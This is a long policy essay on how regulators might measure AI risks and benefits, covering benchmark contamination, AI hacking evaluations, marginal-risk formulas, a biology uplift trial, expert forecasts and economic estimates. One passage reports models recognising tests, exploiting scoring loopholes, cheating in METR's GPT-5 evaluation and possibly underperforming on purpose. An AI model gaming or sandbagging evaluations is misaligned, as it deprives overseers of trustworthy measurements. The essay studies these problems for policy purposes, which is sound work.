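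Some models were passing problems that should have been impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them, and in one case its written reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from three companies about the benchmark. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem and its human repair, including line numbers, when given only the problem's identification code. All the models had seen at least some of the answers in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

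OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80% must be passing some of the broken ones. Broken tasks can raise a score as well as lower it, because hidden tests that check too little can let an incomplete repair through.

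### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models at launch | Under 1% | |
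| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The November figures are ARC Prize's, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two columns differ in what the model can remember between moves. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. The other setup preserves its hidden reasoning and compresses the older parts when the record gets long, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

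The dispute over which score counts began in July, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 itself and got nearly five times the official score. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, replied that testers should not use software built for the benchmark. He accepts general settings that any customer can use, provided the tester reports them and the cost.

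The standard setup is useful for comparing models, but officials assessing a danger should give more weight to the higher score, because attackers will use whichever setup works best. A rule covering models that score above 80% on this test would include or exclude GPT-6.2 Astra depending on the setup. The rule would also have become outdated quickly, since every model did poorly on the test in March, but by September it could barely distinguish the best ones.

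### What a score stands for

Construct validity is psychologists' term for whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure reasoning in unfamiliar situations, and ARC Prize attributes Claude Opus 5's success on it to better reasoning. But Anthropic developed that model after the game format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a check by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of similar puzzles called Witness. Opus 5 improved far less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on similar puzzles, though the scores can't show what Anthropic trained it on.

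Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls METR's tasks unrealistic and quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real jobs: a computer marks the result, nobody else is involved, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. Tests of dangerous abilities also leave out parts of the real work. A written virology exam, for instance, tests knowledge, and somebody could pass it without being able to grow a virus.

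A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Bengio and colleagues report that this and exploiting loopholes in the scoring have become more common, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. When METR tested GPT-5 before its release, it caught many cases of cheating, which raises scores, and judged it unlikely that the model was deliberately underperforming, which would lower them. That judgement relied on reading the model's written reasoning, as METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains, and METR's confidence in the results also depended on answers from OpenAI. Written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what newer models are doing.

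### What a failed test leaves open

One success proves that a model can do a task, but a model that fails ten times may still be able to do it. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it will fail all ten about 90% of the time, yet an attacker who makes a thousand attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once.

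A model may also pass a test it previously failed if it is given more computing power. In AISI's simulated attacks, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. The model failed to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the industrial part. A month later, a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

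General-purpose models are harder to test because they can be used in so many fields. METR expects time horizons to differ enormously from one kind of work to another, so a result in software is weak evidence about chemistry or fraud. Each field needs its own experts to write tasks, its own safe test environment and its own human results for comparison. A testing institute can do this for a handful of dangers, but nobody can do it for every field, let alone every combination of fields. Twenty fields make 190 pairs, and a real plot might require both chemistry and forged purchase orders.

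In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

### The jump that testers did catch

Despite these faults, tests can still detect a large change, and the best evidence is AISI's results for Mythos Preview. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 with the same token limit and number of attempts, so a more generous setup does not explain the gap. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts.

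In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster estimate. AISI could not yet tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

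AISI noted that its test networks had no defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore show that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly protected company networks once somebody had given it access, but not how well it would do against a bank with a security team.

Hacking is unusually well suited to testing, though, because success is easy to check and AISI had three years of earlier results for comparison. An equally large jump in ability in a field nobody had been testing could go unnoticed until somebody used it. AISI's own tests also need replacing, because networks without defences will soon be too easy to show which of the strongest models is better. It plans to build harder tests, with active monitoring and staff who respond to the attack as it happens.

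## Estimating how much harm a capability adds

By December 2026 AISI had a harder hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI tested OpenAI's models on it with their safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports a warning from Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or get past a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be better protected than many real ones.

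An official with these results knows what the models can do, but not how many more companies criminals will hack next year.

### The steps between ability and harm

How much harm a capability adds depends partly on who would misuse the model. A state intelligence service already employs expert hackers, so it would save time by using a model but learn little from it. An amateur has far more to learn, but may lack money, equipment or patience. The harm also depends on how many people try. Most people who could do serious harm don't want to, but AI can make an attack cheap enough to tempt those who do. The other factors are how much the model helps, what defences are in place (including the model's own safeguards) and how much damage a successful attack does.

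For cyberattacks, a simple formula connects these:

$$\text{yearly loss} = N \times a \times p \times (1 - d) \times L$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $p$ the chance that an attempt would work if nobody stopped it, $d$ the share of otherwise successful attempts that defences stop, and $L$ the average loss from a success.

Suppose 200 attackers each launch five attacks a year. Without defences 5% of the attacks would succeed, but defences stop 80% of those, and each successful attack costs $20 million. With these invented figures, 1% of the 1,000 attacks succeed, and the yearly loss is $200 million. Then suppose AI raises the success rate to 1.5% and attracts another 100 attackers.

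| Illustrative case | Attacks | Success rate | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | $200 million |
| AI raises the success rate | 1,000 | 1.5% | $300 million |
| AI also raises the number of attacks | 1,500 | 1.5% | $450 million |
| Defences then stop 90% instead of 80% | 1,500 | 0.75% | $225 million |

A study that measured only success rates would find just $100 million of the $250 million increase. The last row shows that better defences could cancel most of the increase, and defenders can use AI too.

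The example assumes the newcomers are as skilled as the original attackers. If only 0.5% of their attacks succeeded, they would add $50 million instead of $150 million. AI might also lead criminals to attack smaller firms that weren't worth the trouble before, which would raise the number of attacks and lower the average loss.

An average also doesn't show whether losses are spread out or come all at once. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two Federal Reserve economists, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), build a similar formula for AI agents that act on their own. Using illustrative numbers, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. Their main concern is that many agents will run on one model and fail together. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of a failure costing $20 million. If the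 failures are independent, about ten firms have one in a typical year. If they all come from one flaw in a shared model, there are no losses in 99 years out of 100 and a loss of $20 billion in the other. The expected loss is $200 million a year either way.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already cause without it. In the example, it is $250 million, not $450 million.

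The idea became prominent in a debate about open-weight models. Supporters of restrictions argued that nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it, and that users can remove its safeguards. Defenders of open models replied that much of the dangerous information was already on the internet. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed settling such arguments by comparing open models with closed ones and with older technology. Its method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. In order, the analyst specifies the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that the model adds risk, the difficulty of defending against the added risk, and the remaining uncertainty.

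A fraudster can clone a young man's voice and phone his grandmother to ask for bail money. Fraudsters were making such calls long before voice cloning, and banks already question some unusual transfers. So besides testing whether the clone is convincing, an analyst needs to find out how many more grandmothers pay when the voice sounds right, and whether a longer delay on transfers would stop the extra losses.

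Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that studies disagreed partly because they covered different steps and made different assumptions. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, made the same kind of comparison in a report on open-weight models. The report found too little evidence to justify restricting them and advised the government to keep monitoring.

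The comparison is sensible, but the result depends on the baseline, and the baseline moves. Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds less than 10% to yearly losses compared with the best model already available. If twelve releases in a row each add 8%, all of them pass, and losses of $200 million grow to about $500 million. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. (The same kind of argument came up in 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.)

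The regulator could instead compare each model with a world without AI, much as California's law does when it excludes only information that people can get from sources other than AI models. The twelfth release would then appear to add 150%, although blocking it would prevent only a small part of that increase. A regulator needs the comparison with rival models to decide about one release, and the comparison with no AI to decide how much to spend on defences or whether to regulate all developers at once. A company can reasonably defend a release by pointing out that its rivals' models can do the same, but this is a poor argument against a rule that also covers the rivals, unless one of the models is open-weight and can no longer be withdrawn.

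The baseline comparison also goes out of date after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that later fine-tuning can weaken an open model's protections, and recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new comparison. It finds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### A trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure how much a model helps is an uplift study, which gives two groups of people the same task, lets only one group use the model, and compares the results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Before then, most public studies in biology had tested planning on paper, and the few in a real laboratory had ten participants or fewer. Active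 Site's trial was much larger.

They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, chosen to stand in for work that worries biosecurity officials. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with LLMs blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

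The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with LLMs did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The models may still have helped. Only nine people succeeded, and two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs had doubled the odds of success.

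Other measures favoured the LLM group. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the LLM group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a lower chance of success) to 2.62. So the trial is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times more successful, but weak evidence about smaller effects.

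Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, even though one group had LLMs. As the weeks passed, the group with LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while the group without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike experts, can't recognise a wrong answer or don't know what to ask next. If so, people with some training, whom the trial excluded, might gain more from a model.

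The trial also tested only some of the steps an attack would require. Staff supplied the laboratory and the materials, and the participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. The trial did not measure how many people would attempt an attack or whether the police would stop them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, and tools built on them, may help more. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and developers have released several generations of models since. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

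### What experts and forecasters expect

No ethical experiment can measure how often someone will start an epidemic, so researchers ask people to estimate it. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events in general. The survey asked respondents to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

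The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey, so by the participants' own estimates the higher risk already applied.

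That higher figure assumes that a model that scores well on the test would also help real people. The institute checked this assumption in a later survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, who predicted the outcome of Active Site's trial before the results were known. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

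| Median forecast of success on the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated how much LLMs would help. The virologists' forecasts of the success rates were the least accurate, though the comparison is rough because there were only 17 of them. Across the two surveys, participants expected AI to take longer than it did to pass a hard test of laboratory knowledge, and they overestimated how much it would help a beginner at a lab bench. The first error lowers an estimate of risk and the second raises it, so an official can't correct for both by scaling every forecast up or down.

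The agreement between experts and superforecasters in the 2025 survey also doesn't show how much individuals agreed. In the later survey, the median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The definition included laboratory accidents and covered outbreaks that killed 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. A minister who heard only the median would not know that a quarter of the respondents thought the risk was at least three times higher, and another quarter thought it was at least sixty times lower.

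After learning the trial's results, 65 of the respondents answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range became much narrower, although respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group. The survey also asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with newer models and 5% without. They put the outbreak risk in that case at 0.7%, about double the 0.3% they had given before. The fivefold difference in success only doubled their estimate because an attacker needs other things besides skill.

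Defences matter for the same reason. In the 2025 survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass the safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### Models of the whole chain

Estimating total harm means putting a number on every link and multiplying the numbers. Righetti (2025), who also worked on the laboratory trial, does this in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for one threat, an individual or very small group trying to start an epidemic. The six factors are the number of people with a given level of training, the share with the necessary skill, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would spread,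 and the number of deaths if it did.

Righetti puts the current chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year. That chance would rise to about 1.0% with a future AI that could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning, if there were no new safeguards. The number of people with the skill would grow roughly elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk would grow only about sevenfold, largely because Righetti assumes that people with less training are less likely to try. There is little evidence for or against that assumption.

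In Righetti's model, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are long-run averages, and in nearly every year nobody would die. The 90% range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median rise from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. That is close to Righetti's estimate, but the reviewers may have started from the model's figures.

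Cyberattacks are common, so a model of them can start from data on real losses. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), modellers break an attack into factors and pair each one with a measurable indicator of what AI can do. A panel of experts then estimates how each factor would change as its indicator improved. The panel uses the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see the group's answers and reasons, and revise. To save effort, the modellers skip factors that AI could hardly change, such as a step that nearly always succeeded before LLMs existed.

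*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The experts who gave estimates became less certain as the assumed AI ability increased, and gave more weight to extreme losses. Their uncertainty makes sense because nobody has observed an attacker using tools that don't exist yet, but it means the estimates are least reliable for the AI models a government most needs to assess in advance. When the researchers asked LLMs to play the experts, their uncertainty showed no such pattern, so an official relying on the LLMs' estimates could be too confident about future models.

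Simulated panels are appealing because real experts are scarce and expensive. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares them with two human panels on the same questions. In one question, a criminal had a 25% chance of success without AI, and the panels estimated the chance with an AI that could complete a particular hacking exercise but nothing harder. The simulated panels' answers were close to the human medians on such probabilities, although one based on Claude Opus 4.1 gave consistently higher risks. They differed from the human panels on the number of attackers and how many attempts each would make. That difference matters because, in the worked example above, the extra attacks account for more than half of the added loss.

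Small ambiguities can also change the result. According to the briefing for one question, 30% of ransomware victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Both simulated panels estimated a ransom below the figure for a world without LLMs. The question could mean the average payment among those who pay, $550,000, or among all victims, $165,000. The problem went away when the researchers specified which average they wanted. Someone who looked only at the model's final total might never have noticed it.

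*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a specialist workshop, reports that nobody has yet worked out how to check these estimates against real outcomes. Panels of human experts also disagree with one another, so a simulated panel's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate. For now, risk models are better for comparing policies than for predicting total harm. If two analysts disagree tenfold about expected deaths, for example, a model can show that they differ mainly on how many people would attempt an attack, and both may still agree that screening orders would halve the risk.

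### What reports of attacks can show

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) gives advice on defending against attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks". These are programs, originally for security professionals, that set a team of AI agents looking for ways into a network. Criminals now run them on cheap open models or on commercial models, using access bought from illegal resellers. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) quotes the NCSC as saying it had seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had made services unavailable or breached systems.

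Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the attackers relied on basic weaknesses such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. They weren't using new techniques. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security fixes. The volume has increased as predicted, but many attackers have not even needed an unfixed flaw. In the formula, the main change so far seems to be in the number of attempts, $N \times a$, which a test of hacking skill doesn't measure.

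Official counts of serious attacks are less clear. The NCSC received 1,831 reports in the year to August 2026, 80 of them "nationally significant", according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. The year before, it received 1,727 reports, 204 of them nationally significant, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025). Reports rose by 6% and nationally significant cases fell by 61%, in a year when AI's hacking ability was improving very quickly.

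That fall is good news only if the categories meant the same thing in both years. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that year that the country was handling four nationally significant incidents a week. At that rate the total would have passed 80 in about five months, so the agency was probably counting differently. The annual figures also end just before the increase the NCSC noticed in September.

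Financial losses are no easier to track. New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, publishes the direct losses that victims report each quarter. Its *Quarter Three Cyber Security Insights 2025* reports a 118% rise to NZ$12.4 million, and its *Quarter Four Cyber Security Insights 2025* reports a 75% fall to NZ$3.2 million. If AI had increased the underlying losses by 25%, nobody could have detected it in those figures. Britain's losses are larger but also uneven. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* puts the yearly cost to British organisations at almost $20 billion, and says that one attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 caused more than $260 million in direct losses, excluding the harm to its suppliers.

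Even perfect records of losses would not show marginal risk, because they can't show what the losses would have been without AI. Investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used a model at all. A phishing email written by an LLM looks like one written by a careful criminal, and a stolen password works the same way whether a person or a program enters it. Very fast or persistent attacks suggest automation, but ordinary software could automate attacks before LLMs existed. Bengio and colleagues note that some of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI comes from AI companies' security analyses. Those companies can see what happens on their own services, but not what somebody does with an open model on a private computer. The records may therefore show more misuse of closely monitored models than of unmonitored ones, even if the unmonitored models cause more harm.

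Incident reports also omit most failed attacks, which hides much of the benefit of better defences. They are close to useless for very rare events. If AI raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.15% to 1%, as in Righetti's scenario, there would still be a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

Governments could get better evidence on attempts, at least for cyberattacks. The NCSC's advice includes planting tripwires where no legitimate user would go, so that any contact is a warning. A government could run a large set of decoy systems on the same principle, keep them unchanged from year to year, and count the attempts to break in. The count would not depend on which victims reported attacks or how an agency classified them. It would not show how many of the attackers would have come without AI, but a sharp rise soon after the release of a particular open model would be much stronger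 evidence of AI's effect than anything in the current statistics.

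## Estimating the benefits

When a government delays or restricts a model, people lose whatever benefits it would have brought them. Those benefits are as hard to define as the risks, and for the same reason. An LLM's benefits are spread over nearly every field, and no single agency sees more than a few of them. The benefits of an arthritis pill, by contrast, are less pain and easier movement, which doctors can measure.

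Many of the benefits also depend on uses that nobody has found yet. Someone valuing electric power in 1885 could have counted the candles it replaced, but not the refrigerators it would later run. Economists call inventions like electricity and the computer general-purpose technologies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) think AI is another, because it is spreading widely, keeps improving, and lets people build further inventions on it.

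Official statistics are of little help. The US national accounts have no separate line for AI, according to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, a paper from the agency that compiles them. So economists estimate parts of the benefit indirectly.

### Growth of the whole economy

British politicians most often quote an estimate by economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025), in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity (output per unit of labour) over ten years. The range is 0.2 to 0.8 for Italy and Japan, where finance and software make up less of the economy.

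One estimate of AI's economic benefits multiplies three numbers. The first is how much AI improves a task, set at 30%, the average of the three most precise experimental results. The second is the share of tasks that AI can speed up, which is 50% to 80% in finance and software but 10% to 30% in farming and construction. The third is the share of firms that will use AI in their core business by 2034, projected from the spread of electricity, computers and mobile phones. To illustrate with invented round figures, a 30% gain on 40% of tasks in half of all firms comes to 6% over ten years, or about 0.6 points a year.

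The 0.4 figure is based on slow adoption, and the 1.3 figure on fast adoption with extra software built around the models. The range doesn't account for possible error in the 30% figure. It also relies on a judgement of what LLMs could do in 2023 and, because there was no comparable survey, on an estimate of current British adoption.

In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee converted the range into pounds. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) gives up to £38 billion of extra output each year, and an economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Both figures use the top of the range. At the bottom, the same calculation gives about £12 billion a year and £120 billion after ten years.

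Ministers have given different dates for the same range. In June Rachel Reeves, speaking as Chancellor at the AI Adoption Summit, said the gain could be up to £140 billion by 2035. In October the minister Kanishka Narayan gave £55–140 billion in 2030 and called the estimates "hugely uncertain", in a written answer published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At 1.3 points a year, the gain would pass £140 billion in under four years, so 2030 fits the arithmetic better. Narayan was answering a question about a different £400 billion, which an earlier government plan had promised by 2030. That figure came from a report commissioned by Google and is unrelated to the committee's.

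Other economists start from a similar formula and get very different results. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the inputs that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, used in 2024 beside those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks AI can do or help with | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
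| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the value (adjusted) | 53.5% | 57% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Each input differs by at most a factor of three, but their products differ by a factor of ten. These totals measure output relative to labour and capital together, so they aren't directly comparable with the OECD's. Filippucci and colleagues put Acemoglu's result at about 0.1 points a year. In October 2026 Acemoglu still expected AI to add about 1.5% to GDP over ten years, according to Business Today's *‘AI won’t take your job anytime soon’*. In Britain that would be roughly £44 billion, a ninth of the committee's figure.

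The evidence since 2024 makes the lowest estimates look too low. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 American finance chiefs. The results, which Imas summarises in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, imply that AI raised output per worker by 0.4% to 0.8% in 2025 alone, depending on the industry. The executives thought the gains were larger than their revenue figures showed. The paper describes firms' use of AI as widespread but shallow.

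National figures are harder to interpret. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford estimates that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and credits AI with some of the growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* counters that spending on data centres could explain much of it, and notes that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. Carollo and colleagues think the pickup mostly predates generative AI, though they expect large and lasting effects later.

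AI could add more to growth than the OECD's top figure. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) call yearly growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a baseline. If growth without AI would be about 2%, that baseline would mean AI adds roughly twice the OECD's maximum.

### What people would accept to give up a chatbot

Most people pay nothing for a chatbot, so GDP leaves out much of its value to them. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refused each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user.

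In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, raises the annual total to $183 billion for July, because the number of users had grown, although the average value had slipped slightly.

The median user would have given up AI for about $11. The average is so much higher because a minority value it far more, and 12% would not have given it up even for $500. The survey offered nothing higher, so the true total may be larger. But the question was hypothetical, and people don't always do what they say they would. Nearly half the respondents also use AI at work, so adding the $172 billion to an estimate of economic growth would count some of the benefit twice.

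### Single fields

Within a single field, researchers can sometimes measure AI's benefits as carefully as a drug regulator would. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, half had standard breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, and half had screening supported by AI. By Imas's account, radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, without raising more false alarms. Finding more cancers doesn't help a woman whose tumour would never have made her ill, so the number of cancers that appear between screenings is a better measure. Gommers and colleagues, who reported the trial in *The Lancet* in January 2026, counted 82 of these with AI and 93 without, and did not find the difference statistically significant.

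The mammography trial provides some of the best evidence that AI benefits patients, but the program it tested only reads mammograms, and a law on frontier models would not have delayed it. The trial's results don't show the benefits of LLMs, so they are not a reason to release one quickly.

Evidence on general-purpose models in science is broader and weaker. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. When METR timed 16 experienced programmers in 2025, they were 19% slower with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. Models have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may be gone, but the scientists' savings are still self-reported. About 41% of the scientists also said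 that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, against 25% who said it had shrunk. If laboratories can't run more experiments, the time saved may produce few extra discoveries.

### The cost of a delay

All these estimates compare AI with no AI, but a regulator deciding about one model needs to know its marginal benefit, meaning what it adds over the best model already on sale. The regulator should measure marginal risk from the same baseline, because comparing a model's benefits with a world without AI, and its harms with those of a rival model, would make almost any release look good.

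For example, suppose AI is worth £38 billion a year to Britain, and a new model would add 10% to that. Both the 10% and the use of the committee's figure as a fixed yearly value are for illustration. The government holds the model back for 30 days:

$$£38\text{ billion} \times 10\% \times \frac{30}{365} \approx £0.3\text{ billion}$$

Without the 10%, the estimate would be £3.1 billion, which is the cost of switching off every AI model in the country for a month. A delay would cost less because people could still use the older models.

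For many users the loss would be smaller still. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which suggests that the average person could easily switch between them. The developer could lose a lot of money if its customers left for a rival, but the rival would gain much of it. A research laboratory that needs the strongest model would lose more than a casual user.

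Critics of delay reply that the costs mount up. The committee's £38 billion is growth, so each year's gain adds to the last. After ten years, with AI adding £400 billion a year, the same delay to the same kind of model would cost £3.3 billion. If a permanent rule delayed the whole growth path by 30 days, Britain would lose about £3.1 billion every year, starting with the first. That is the most a standing rule could cost on the committee's figures, and it assumes that all the growth comes from new releases. In the OECD's calculation, most of it comes from firms adopting AI, which could continue with the models already on sale.

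Delays could also compound if they slowed research, since AI companies now use their models to build the next ones. But a rule on public release doesn't restrict that internal use. A rule that stopped developers from using new models internally would give up more of the benefits, though it would also address dangers that a release rule can't.

The case for delaying a model also depends on what rival countries do. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. The companies behind most of the strongest models are American or Chinese. If Britain alone held a model back, British firms would wait while attackers abroad used it against them. Britain would lose as much from the delay as it would if other countries joined in, but it would be less protected. This is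 a strong argument against a small country acting alone, but a weaker one against the United States, whose framework already lets officials ask for up to 30 days' access before release.

Some benefits are lives saved. If a hypothetical new model would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, a 30-day delay would lead to about 80 deaths, and comparing them with £0.3 billion would miss the point. The regulator could prevent some of these deaths by letting hospitals use the model during the delay. Anthropic did something similar for software security in 2026.

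### When the benefit and the risk are the same ability

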